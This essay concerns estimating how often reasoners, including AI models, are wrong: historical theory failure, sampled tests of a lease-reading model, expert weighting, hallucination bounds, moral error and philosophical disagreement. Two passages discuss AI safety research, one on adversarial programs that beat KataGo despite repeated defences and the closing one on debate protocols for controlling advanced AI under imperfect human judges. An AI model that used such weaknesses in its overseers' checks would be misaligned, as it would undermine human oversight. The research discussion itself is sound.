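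The accepted value for the speed of light changed by a tiny amount, but scientists have abandoned some ideas altogether. Eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Physicists later explained heat as a fluid called caloric, and light as waves in an ether that filled space. These theories explained a good deal and made some correct predictions, yet phlogiston, caloric and the ether don't exist.

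In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan used a list of such theories against *scientific realists*, who think that our best theories are at least roughly true. Realists often argue that the success of these theories would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan replied that success has often accompanied falsehood. The argument that philosophers now call the *pessimistic induction* goes a step further:

1. Many past theories were as successful, in their day, as a good theory is expected to be.
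2. Most of them turned out to be false.
3. Current theories have the same kind of evidence in their favour.
4. So most current theories are probably false too.

Some realists reply that the sample is unfair, because Laudan chose his examples and did not count the theories that lasted. Peter Lewis argued in 2001 that even a complete count could mislead. If each of ten sciences went through four false theories and then settled on a true one, history would contain 40 overturned theories and 10 surviving ones. The apparent failure rate would be 80%, although every current theory would be true.

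A better method is to choose a date, list the theories that scientists accepted then, and count how many have survived. In the imaginary example, every theory on an early list would have failed and every theory on a recent list would have survived, a trend that can't be seen in the 80% figure. Ludwig Fahrbach argues that most work in real science is recent, while the standard examples of failure come from much earlier. Recent theories have had less time to fail, though, which weakens his argument.

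#### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford gave a narrower argument in 2006. Scientists often list the possible explanations, rule out all but one, and accept the one that remains. This works only if the true explanation is on the list. Stanford argues that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of it, even when the evidence they had would have supported it.

One of Stanford's main examples is heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On Stanford's account, the options Darwin compared did not include the possibility that a parent and child resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material.

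Ruling out rival explanations can make people too confident in the one that remains. Suppose a doctor gives each of three possible causes of an illness a 30% probability and leaves 10% for a cause she hasn't thought of. Tests rule out two of the causes, and their results are just as likely under the third cause as under an unknown one. The probability of the third cause rises from 30% to 75%, but the probability of an unknown cause also rises, from 10% to 25%. If she had left nothing for unknown causes, she would now be certain of the third.

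A historical record would help with the 10%. She could look up similar cases and count how often the final diagnosis was missing from the doctors' original list. This is more precise than asking how often doctors are wrong, and it applies only to conclusions that depend on ruling out the alternatives, not to a broken bone that shows up clearly on an X-ray.

Some critics reply that today's scientists are more numerous and better trained, and so less likely to miss an alternative. This may be true, but a large community can share the same education and assumptions, and only later scientists could identify the alternatives it has missed.

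#### Did the useful parts survive?

Realists such as Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos reply that scientists rarely discard a successful theory entirely. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel, who believed in an ether, worked out equations for how much light a surface reflects. Physicists later dropped the ether but kept the equations. If the successful predictions came from the equations and didn't depend on the ether, the history of optics is no reason to doubt the parts of current theories that produce their successful predictions.

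Stanford replies that people identify these parts only in hindsight. Nineteenth-century physicists did not think the ether was an unnecessary part of the theory. James Clerk Maxwell, whose equations for electricity and magnetism replaced Fresnel's account of light, still thought that waves needed something to travel through. If realists call whatever current science has kept "useful", then the useful parts survived by definition, and the label doesn't help us predict which parts of current science will last.

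This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to find errors in advance. The realist needs a rule that a physicist could have applied in 1850. In 1989 John Worrall suggested that the mathematical structure of a theory tends to survive even when its account of what the world is made of does not. This rule fits Fresnel's theory and the speed of light, whose measured value barely changed while physicists' ideas about light changed completely. It is less useful for Darwin's particles, since his theory had hardly any mathematics to keep.

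### When a base rate points to a particular answer

Base rates can help identify weak answers when the rates differ between classes that people can tell apart beforehand. Suppose a reader has two psychology papers. One reports a simple effect with a p-value of 0.0005, and the other reports that mood changes the effect of advertising, with a p-value of 0.045. She can decide to check the second paper first without knowing anything about advertising. Political forecasts allow similar comparisons, since each has a date by which it is right or wrong.

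If the class is as broad as "successful scientific theories", the same rate of overturning applies to plate tectonics, the germ theory of disease and the latest idea about dark matter. This lowers confidence in all of them but doesn't show which is more likely to be wrong. Arguments from past moral errors have the same problem, and people also disagree about which of the old answers were errors.

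A high failure rate doesn't always point to a better answer. If 64% of similar findings failed to replicate, it makes sense to bet that the next one will fail too, because a finding either replicates or it doesn't. But if most theories of a disease have been wrong, that doesn't make a rival to the leading theory right, because the rival belongs to the same class. Someone who rejects the leading theory for this reason should move much of the probability they had given it to explanations that nobody has proposed yet.

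## Testing a reasoner on questions with known answers

A base rate describes how often other people's answers were wrong. Someone can estimate how often a particular adviser or AI model is wrong by asking it questions whose answers she already knows or can pay to find out.

Suppose a property company has 10,000 leases and needs to know which allow the tenant to leave early. An AI model can read them all overnight, while a lawyer needs an hour for each. The company can't check every answer, but it can check some and infer how the model did on the rest.

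### Drawing and scoring the test

The company should start by defining the class of questions, preferably narrowly, because a good score on legal questions in general, or even on other questions about the same leases, may not predict performance on that class. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' performance varied widely between prediction tasks built from the same dataset. Asking the models to rate their own skill from a description of the task was a comparatively unreliable substitute for testing them.

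Next, the company needs a sample. Its lawyers have already read 600 leases, but only because of disputes, so these are probably odder than most. It would do better to number all 10,000, let a computer pick some at random, and pay a lawyer to read those. Nobody should then swap a lease for another because it looks too easy or unfairly drafted. (Hand-picked questions can also make a reasoner look more overconfident than it is.)

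The model should read the test leases under the same instructions as the other leases and state its confidence in each answer. The company can then compare the model's accuracy with its average confidence. Where the model and the lawyer disagree, the lawyer may be wrong, so a second lawyer should check those leases. She should also check some of the leases on which they agreed, since rechecking only the disagreements can raise the model's score but never lower it.

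### What 30 right answers show

Say the model gets all 30 test leases right. If its true error rate is *e*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *e*)³⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

$$e = 1-0.05^{1/30}\approx 0.095$$

So a model that is wrong 9.5% of the time would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score. The company can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 9.5%, so the model could still get as many as 950 of the 10,000 leases wrong. After a perfect score on *n* questions, this limit is roughly 3/*n*.

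| Test questions | Highest plausible error rate after no errors | After one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Small tests reveal even less about calibration. Suppose the model gives 90% confidence on each of 30 questions. If it is perfectly calibrated, it has a 97% chance of getting at least 24 right. If its true accuracy is only 80%, the chance is still 61%.

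These figures hold only if the test leases resemble the others. Suppose a tenth of the company's leases date from before 1980, and the model gets all of those wrong and the rest right. A random sample of 30 leases has only a 4% chance of including none of the older ones. But if the company draws its sample from a digital archive that starts in 1980, the model will get a perfect score whether it is tested on 30 leases or 3,000, and the table's figures won't apply to the company's leases as a whole. Similarly, a person who names each country's largest city can pass a test on national capitals but fail one on American state capitals.

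Sometimes nobody can sample the real questions, because they concern the future or haven't been asked yet. The tester then has to argue that the test questions are similar enough to the real ones, since the calculation can't show this.

### Looking for clusters of error

An overall error rate can hide a kind of question that the model often gets wrong. Suppose the company tests the model on 200 leases and it gets 20 wrong, or 10%. It gets 12 of the 30 amended leases wrong (40%), but only 8 of the other 170 (about 5%). The model may be reading the original clause and overlooking the amendment.

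To find such clusters, the company can sort the errors by features that are visible before anyone knows the answer, such as a lease's age, its length or the firm that drafted it. Sorting by many features will also turn up false patterns. If 20 unrelated features each have a 5% chance of producing an apparent cluster by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The company should draw a fresh sample of amended leases and test the model again. If the model gets about 40% of those wrong too, the cluster is real.

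### Cooke's classical model

Experts often have to estimate quantities for which there is little data, such as how likely a volcano is to erupt or a dam to fail. In Roger Cooke's *classical model*, which he set out in 1991, experts first answer "seed" questions whose answers are known to the person running the exercise but not to them. Experts who do well on the seed questions get more weight when their answers to the real questions are combined.

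In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), experts estimated how food prices would change under different forms of Brexit and answered seed questions about past changes in food prices. Each expert privately gave a best estimate and the lowest and highest plausible values. The seed questions were about the right subject, but answers about past prices couldn't show who would best predict the effects of an unprecedented event.

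Experts usually give three numbers for each seed. The true value should fall below the lowest number 5% of the time, below the middle one 50% of the time and below the highest 95% of the time. The three numbers mark out four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If *o* is the share of the *N* seeds that actually fell in each range and *q* the share expected, the mismatch is

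$$D = 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} o_i \ln\frac{o_i}{q_i}$$

An expert's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. Here are the results for two imaginary experts who answered 20 seeds:

| | Below the lowest number | Lowest to middle | Middle to highest | Above the highest | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
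| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Clara | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| David | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

The model multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. Narrow ranges add little to an expert's weight if the true values keep falling outside them. Even if David's information score is twice Clara's, his weight is only 0.012 compared with her 0.62, so he contributes about 2% of the combined forecast.

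#### How well the weighting works

Cooke and Louis Goossens compared three ways of combining experts' forecasts across 45 studies: Cooke's weights, equal weights, and relying on the best expert alone. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke's weights scored highest in 27 studies and beat equal weights in 44. It also faults the comparison for judging the forecasts by the same formula that had set the weights, and on the same seed questions. A fairer comparison would use some of the seed questions to set the weights and the others to judge the forecasts.

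The small number of seeds is another weakness. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten seeds are too few to establish whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. A few questions can also change an expert's weight substantially. If two more true values had fallen inside David's outer limits, one on each side of his middle number, his calibration score would have been 0.10 and his share of the forecast would have risen from 2% to 25%.

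Critics such as Robert Clemen and Franco Flandoli have also complained that the weights are sensitive to the choice of seeds, and that the calibration score is not a "proper" scoring rule, under which experts get their best expected score by stating what they believe. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) adds that the seeds may not be independent. If 20 seeds all concern food prices in one year of high inflation, an expert who underestimated inflation may get most of them wrong for the same reason. By the formula for correlated advisers, 20 seeds whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 count as about four independent ones.

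*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used Cooke's method to combine several language models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. Cooke's weights gave 85.85% accuracy with five seed questions per subject and 87.42% with fifty. Weighting the models by their accuracy gave about 85.1% regardless of the number of seeds. Another scheme, global weighting, did better than Cooke's with five seeds (86.52%) but worse with fifty (86.78%). The gains from Cooke's weights are small and depend on having many seeds.

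The case for seed questions is stronger than the case for this formula. Even without the weights, the researchers in the Brexit study could have used the seed questions to see which experts, if any, gave ranges that were far too narrow.

### Predicting success on a single question

A sample gives an error rate for a class of questions, but a user usually wants to know whether the model will get the next one right. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for estimating this, called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which compares what the question demands with what the model can do.

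A language model rates each question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science, and how unusual the question is. Ratings run from 0, meaning no demand of that kind, to "5+". The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks this way and gave them to 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the second demand is 4 and its ability there is only 2.

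The researchers trained a separate program for each model to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. They scored each program by its AUROC, which is the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a random question the model got right than to a random one it got wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

| Questions | AUROC | Average gap between forecast and actual success rates |
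|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks (whole collections of tasks) | 0.75 | 4 points |

A language model that the researchers trained to make the same forecasts did equally well on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on unfamiliar tasks, and it did much worse on unfamiliar benchmarks. ADeLe's score also fell, most sharply for models that reason step by step before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the mix of demands their questions covered and a shortage of questions too hard for the best models.

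Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web page about the research, claims about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will succeed on new tasks. The preprint gives AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for those two models, but on familiar tasks. If the claim comes from those figures, 88% is not the share of forecasts that were right, and it was not measured on unfamiliar tasks. Accuracy can also overstate how well the method works. OpenAI's o1, one of the 15 models, answered 84% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have been 84% accurate for that model.

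ADeLe is best suited to finding questions that are too hard for a model. It could still predict that the model will correctly answer a question that looks easy on every scale but contains a misleading cue.

Later work has extended the approach. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies it to jobs, but warns that its profiles describe models on their own, while companies often give models tools and memory that make up for their weaknesses. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same ratings to study what models tend to do as well as what they can do.

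In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, which consist of a language model and a "scaffold", the software that lets the model open files and run programs. They estimate a separate ability for each part, add the two together, and subtract the difficulty of the task. If the model scores 1, the scaffold 0.5 and the task 2, the result is −0.5, which corresponds to a 38% chance of success. On all four benchmarks, this method forecast results on new tasks significantly better than each agent's average success rate did. However, some of the forecasts used the correct solution and the tests that check it, which are available to a benchmark's designer but not to a programmer with a new problem.

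### Predicting errors from how a model learned

A tester may be able to predict some of a model's errors without asking it anything. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analysed facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays, which can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

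Their argument starts from an estimate that the mathematician Alan Turing devised. Suppose a small collection of text mentions Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two other people's once each. Two of these ten mentions, or 20%, are of people who appear only once. Turing's estimate gives about a 20% chance that the next birthday mentioned will be that of someone who hasn't appeared yet, because the number of people who appear only once indicates how many others were left out by chance.

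In its first stage of training, a language model learns to imitate its training text. If the text usually states a date when it mentions a birthday, a well-calibrated model will state one equally often, even for people who don't appear in the text. For those people it has to guess, and 364 of the 365 dates are wrong. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, we should expect the model to give false answers about birthdays at least about 20% of the time.

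The exact bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *s* is the share of the *N* training examples that state a fact no other example states, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If *s* is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million.

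A model that answered from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would make no such errors. The bound allows this because such a model would imitate the text poorly, making δ large. Further training after the first stage often makes models less calibrated, but it could also teach them to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that doesn't.

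"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and giving one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and minus nine for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%. The property company could score its own test this way.

The theory helps to identify suspect questions because a user can often guess whether many people have written about a fact. But it doesn't explain every invented answer. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of the argument, notes that titles of academic articles probably appear many times in training text, so there is no statistical reason that a model must make them up. The theory also doesn't explain errors such as DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which apparently happened because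 models receive text in chunks of several letters. A related model that spelled out the word counted them correctly.

#### Errors that come back every time

DeepSeek-V3 gave a different birthday each time, so a user could have caught the error by asking twice. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes "committed" failures, in which a model settles on a wrong line of reasoning early. The model may then repeat the same wrong answer every time, so asking twice would not always reveal the error.

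The researchers used questions with known answers to look for warning signs within a single answer. At each step a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a program can learn which patterns of uncertainty tend to precede a wrong answer. In committed failures, the early part of the reasoning gave a better warning than the whole of it. In other failures the uncertainty kept building, so the program needed the whole of the reasoning. The results matched these predictions in 20 of 23 combinations of model and test. But the program needs a moderate number of failures to learn from, so the method is hard to use on a model that is seldom wrong.

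### The questions that 30 models missed

Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, put 8,640 four-option French quiz questions to 30 openly available models. All 30 models got the same 362 questions wrong, or 4.2% of the total.

Chance can't explain this, so something was leading the models away from the right answers. Even if every model had guessed independently on every question, the probability of all 30 missing a given one would be 0.75³⁰, and we would expect only one or two such questions in the whole quiz.

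Many of the 362 questions ask for small details that people rarely write down. One asks about the colour of the label on a bottle of Delirium Tremens, a Belgian beer, and another asks where a pigeon's uropygial gland is. The share of questions that every model missed was highest in programming (7.2%) and music (6.2%), followed by food and brands (5.6% each). It was 0.6% in history and zero in mathematics.

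How obscure a fact seems to a person is a poor guide to whether models will answer a question about it correctly. All 30 models gave the correct diameter of a golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India, but only four correctly identified what was on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, received from a merchant. Mosolova and Seddah gave five French speakers questions on the six topics that models found hardest, which included French cheeses and the tennis player John McEnroe. The people did better than the models, and their scores fell gradually as the questions got harder, while the models scored close to chance even on questions for beginners.

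Many of the models' errors across the whole quiz seem to come from missing information. When the researchers let two of the smaller models search the web, one improved from 47% to 79% and the other from 51% to 63%.

The 4.2% figure is less certain than it looks because the researchers didn't independently check every answer in the key. If only 1% of the official answers were wrong, models that answered correctly would tend to be marked wrong on the same 86 questions. All the models were also fairly small, so stronger commercial models may well answer many of the questions these models missed.

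### Searching for failures

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare weaknesses. If a model fails on one question in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 random questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Testers can instead search for failures deliberately.

The best-known example comes from the board game Go, in which players surround territory with stones. By 2022, computer programs had been better than the best human players for several years. That year, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest. The new program won most of its games against KataGo, although it was not good at Go in general. Its main tactic was to let KataGo build a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo didn't recognise the danger until it was too late. A strong amateur learned the tactic and beat KataGo with it, and it also worked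 against other leading programs.

This weakness was hardly visible in ordinary games, probably because such rings seldom form when both sides are trying to play well. KataGo's record against normal opponents was accurate, but it came from games with different kinds of positions.

The weakness was hard to repair. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, and in 2024 several of the same researchers tested other defences, including repeated training against new attackers and a different neural network design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attacking programs beat every defence. A program that passes a test on its old failures may have learned to avoid only those failures, so the tester needs to search again from scratch after each repair.

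A search can show that a weakness exists, but not how often it causes errors. The property company could ask someone to write leases that its model misreads, and she would probably succeed, but the company would still need the random sample to estimate how many of its 10,000 answers are wrong. The search becomes more important if tenants find out that a model reads the leases and start drafting clauses that it will misread.

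## Questions in ethics, philosophy and AI alignment that have no answer key

Nobody can look up whether it is wrong to eat meat, whether people have free will, or whether an AI system much cleverer than its makers will stay honest, and no expert can check the answers as a lawyer can check a reading of a lease. Either no result will ever show who was right, or it will come too late to help, so we can't score a reasoner on a sample of these questions.

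We can still show that some of the answers are wrong. If two people contradict each other, or one person's verdict changes with the wording of a question, at least one of the two answers is mistaken. But these tests don't show which answer is right, and they miss any error that everyone makes consistently.

### Wrongs that a society doesn't notice

*The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) argues that Western societies, and the United States in particular, are probably doing something terrible without knowing it. Williams defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing (closer to death or slavery than to an insult) that happens on a large scale and for which many members of society are responsible.

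Williams's first argument is inductive. Almost every past society discriminated brutally, fought needless wars or tortured prisoners, and many of the people involved thought they were doing right. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, even though they kept slaves and crucified people. People today are in much the same position, since they can see how much their values have improved but not what they still get wrong. He adds that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

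This argument assumes that present values are correct when it judges the past. A Roman who judged earlier societies by Roman values would also have found them full of errors. But this objection offers little comfort, because if present values are right about the past, whole societies have been confidently wrong about grave matters, and if they are wrong, people today are already making a moral mistake, though perhaps a harmless one.

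The second argument resembles the historian's reasoning about her book. Suppose someone considers 15 practices, such as abortion, imprisoning so many people and neglecting distant poverty, and is 95% sure of each that it is not a moral catastrophe. If the 15 judgments are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so she should think it more likely than not that at least one is false.

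The figure depends on how the possible errors are related. Some exclude each other, since a country can't punish criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 errors excluded each other, the chance that one of them was real would rise from 54% to 75%. But errors can also share a cause. In the extreme case, all 15 practices are wrong if one background assumption is wrong, for example that people owe much less to strangers than to their neighbours. The chance of any catastrophe is then only 5%, but all 15 would occur together.

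Williams assumes that there are moral facts to be wrong about, and people who reject that assumption can reject both arguments. For everyone else, the arguments make a good case that some serious error is likely, though Williams acknowledges that they don't identify it.

### Appiah's three signs

In 2010 the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah tried to narrow the search. His essay *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?*, which ran in The Washington Post and on The Root, proposes three signs that later generations will condemn a practice:

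- People have already heard the arguments against it.
- Its defenders appeal to custom, human nature or necessity, and seldom offer a moral argument of their own.
- Those who benefit from it avoid looking at what it involves.

Appiah's main illustration was slavery. Crisis Magazine's *What's Headed to History's Dustbin* quotes him as saying that the case against it had existed for centuries. *Here today, condemned tomorrow* gives his example of the third sign, that people who ate sugar or wore cotton didn't think about the slaves who had grown it. Abolitionists responded with drawings of slave ships and accounts of the suffering on board. Appiah then applied the signs to four practices of his own day, including the treatment of prisoners and industrial meat production.

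Slavery is a poor test of the signs, because he drew them partly from it. Britain's use of small boys to climb and clean chimneys is a fairer test. Campaigners had described the boys' burns, deformities and deaths since the 1770s. Master sweeps and their supporters in Parliament replied that brushes couldn't clean crooked flues and that houses would catch fire. Householders who wanted clean chimneys had good reason not to ask how the boys climbed them. Parliament passed several weak laws before an effective one in 1875, and hardly anyone would now defend the practice. An observer in 1800 who used all three signs would have judged it correctly.

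Appiah's signs work poorly for alcohol. By 1910, Americans had heard the arguments against drinking for most of a century. Defenders of drinking appealed to custom and to the jobs and tax revenue that depended on it. Brewers and drinkers had reasons not to look closely at the families of drunkards. An observer could easily have concluded that later generations would condemn the sale of alcohol. The United States banned it in 1920 but lifted the ban in 1933, and Americans now mostly remember the ban as the mistake. Appiah notes that the Prohibition movement was hard to tell apart from abolition at the time.

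An observer who already knows how a moral debate turned out can interpret the second sign to fit the outcome. Defenders of drink appealed to personal liberty, which is a moral argument, so one could say the sign was missing for alcohol. But slaveholders offered moral arguments too. In 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun called slavery "a positive good", and many preachers defended it from the Bible. If the sign can be present for slavery despite these arguments, it can also be present for alcohol.

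The signs can also miss a wrong. American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people in the 20th century. Supporters of the policy offered many moral arguments, such as a duty to spare future children from suffering, so the second sign would have counted in its favour. The first sign can't detect a wrong that nobody has raised yet. Williams gives the strange example that each human brain may contain a second consciousness, which takes orders from the first and has never been able to complain.

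A better test would list the practices people were debating in some past year, score each on the three signs using documents from that year, and count how many people later condemned. This test would still use present opinion as the answer key. Suppose that 20% of the practices were condemned, and that all three signs were present for 80% of those and 40% of the others. A practice with all three signs would then have a 33% chance of being condemned later. That would justify re-examining the practice, but not assuming that its critics are right.

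### Do trained philosophers resist order and wording?

Even if nobody can say which moral judgements are correct, researchers may be able to test whether irrelevant factors affect experts' judgements. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman did this in two studies.

The first study, in 2012, compared 324 professional philosophers with 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside universities. Participants judged pairs of imaginary cases. In one, a runaway railway car is about to kill five people, and a bystander can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man in front of the car. People were more likely to give both cases the same rating if they read about the push first than if they read about the switch first. The effect was about as large among philosophers as in the other two groups. The order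 of the cases also influenced which general moral principles philosophers endorsed afterwards, although we might expect philosophers to judge cases by their principles.

Showing people the same cases in different orders can reveal errors without an answer key. If 70% of people approve of an action when they see the cases in one order and 50% approve in the other, then at least 20% would have answered differently if the order had been reversed. Those people are wrong in one of the two orders, whichever answer is correct.

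The second study, in 2015, added a test of wording based on a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the original experiment, 72% of people chose the certain option. When the same programmes were worded in terms of deaths (400 will die for certain, or there is a two-thirds chance that all 600 will), 78% chose the gamble. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers were no less vulnerable to such wording than other academics. Making them wait and asking them to think about other ways of describing the case didn't help, and neither did familiarity with the problem, claimed expertise on it, or a previously settled opinion.

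These studies could have missed a small advantage for philosophers. If half of the 324 philosophers saw each order, the size of their order effect is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. In 2022 Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethics specialists on five biases and found them vulnerable to some, though they did slightly better than laypeople in some cases. Philosophers also normally work on questions by publishing arguments that other philosophers spend years attacking, not by filling in surveys. If this process removes errors that individual judgement doesn't, philosophers should gradually come to agree.

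### How far philosophers agree

David Chalmers argued in 2015 that philosophers have not converged much on the big questions in philosophy. His main evidence was a 2009 survey he ran with David Bourget, in which 931 philosophers from leading departments chose between standard positions. The last column below adds up the shares of respondents who favoured the less popular positions. If at most one position on each question is right, at least that share accepted or leaned towards a wrong one.

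| Question | Positions | Minimum share in error |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world that we know about? | Yes 82%, sceptics 5%, idealists 4% | 9% |
| Does God exist? | No 73%, yes 15% | 15% |
| Is free will compatible with determinism? | Yes 59%, no but we have free will 14%, we have none 12% | 26% |
| Is the mind wholly physical? | Yes 56%, no 27% | 27% |
| Which theory of ethics is right? | Duties 26%, consequences 24%, virtues 18% | 42% |

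(The remaining respondents were undecided, rejected the options or gave some other answer.)

Chalmers reasoned that if philosophers haven't converged on one answer, they can't have converged on the true one. He contrasted philosophy with mathematics and the natural sciences, where experts now agree on many questions that once divided them. There was no similar survey of philosophers a century earlier, so the claim that they have converged slowly also depends on how one reads the history.

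One objection is that questions leave philosophy once people learn how to answer them, as questions about motion did when physics, once called "natural philosophy", became a separate subject. Only the unanswered questions remain, which makes philosophy look less successful than it is, just as an exam made up of questions that earlier AI models failed makes those models look weak. This affects how we should judge philosophers, but it doesn't help someone who has to answer one of the remaining questions. Chalmers also accepted that philosophers make other kinds of progress. They draw better distinctions, find new arguments, and learn what follows from what.

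The figures in the last column are only minimums. If everybody in the survey had said that the mind is physical, the minimum would have been zero, even though they could all have been wrong.

### Slow correction and failed formal solutions

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about philosophy and AI, thinks philosophical errors are dangerous because they come to light slowly. People can easily accept a wrong idea and are then hard to talk out of it, so later thinking depends on which ideas happened to come first. He points to the split between analytic and continental philosophy, and to philosophers within each tradition who disagree, feel sure of their own views and seldom change them. He hopes humanity still makes progress in the long run, but suspects the process would not withstand much outside pressure.

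Dai doubts that mathematics can replace such slow argument, because formal solutions to philosophical problems have tended to look good at first and then turn out to be flawed. One of his examples is Solomonoff's method of prediction, which no person or machine can run. The other is decision theory, which tries to state what makes a choice rational. Suppose an extremely reliable predictor lets you take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. She put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. On one theory, the rational choice is the one that would be the best news, so you should leave the $1,000. On another, it is the one with the best effects, so you should take both boxes, because the money is already in place. Critics of each theory can describe a case where following it looks absurd. In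 the 2009 survey, 31% of philosophers would take both boxes, 21% would take one, and the rest chose neither answer.

Logic can correct a philosophical error without any experiment. In 1893 Gottlob Frege published the first volume of a system meant to derive arithmetic from logic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself if and only if it isn't. Frege's system allowed such a set, so it contained a contradiction, and Frege accepted this at once. In 1963 Edmund Gettier persuaded most philosophers, in a three-page paper, that a justified true belief isn't always knowledge.

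A contradiction shows that at least one belief is wrong, but not which one. Suppose someone believes that suffering matters equally whoever feels it, that chickens in cages suffer a great deal, and that it is fine to cage them to make eggs slightly cheaper. She may decide that caging them is wrong. Her brother, who started with the same beliefs, may decide that the suffering of chickens matters less. Both are now consistent, but they disagree. Logic corrects some errors quickly, especially in exact theories, but it leaves many consistent positions to choose from.

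Geoffrey Irving, who works on AI alignment at the UK's AI Security Institute, is more hopeful than Dai about imperfect theories. He compares them to Newton's physics, which is false but works very well within limits, some of which physicists noticed long before they had a replacement. (Astronomers knew by 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit, 56 years before Einstein explained why.) Someone who knows where a theory has been tested can refuse to use it elsewhere. Dai replies that nobody can state the limits within which our theories of rational choice are right. He also asks what would happen to a society that had to answer all its physics questions with Newton's theory while an opponent knew better. Irving accepts that his approach works only if imperfect answers are good enough, and doesn't claim to know that they are.

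### Judges who are wrong in unknown places

Their disagreement matters in practice because some plans for controlling advanced AI rely on human answers to hard questions. In one plan, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and break the dispute into smaller questions until it depends on ones that a person can judge. Even a perfect debate can reach the wrong result if the person makes systematic errors on those smaller questions.

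In 2025 Irving proposed a weaker assumption than that the human judges are right. Let μ (mu) be a distribution of questions, which states how often each question comes up. The assumption is that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε (epsilon) of questions drawn from μ, and that nobody knows which ones:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}(\text{the human answer to } x \text{ is wrong}) \le \varepsilon$$

He also sketched a way to make debate safe under this assumption. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues that it isn't. Bob may reject human answers and replace them with any others, as long as his rule for rejecting them would apply to at most a fraction ε of questions from μ. In theory, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that doesn't depend on any such small set of answers. An argument that rests on one human judgement will fail because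 Bob will reject that judgement, but an argument with many separate supports may succeed.

#### Which questions count?

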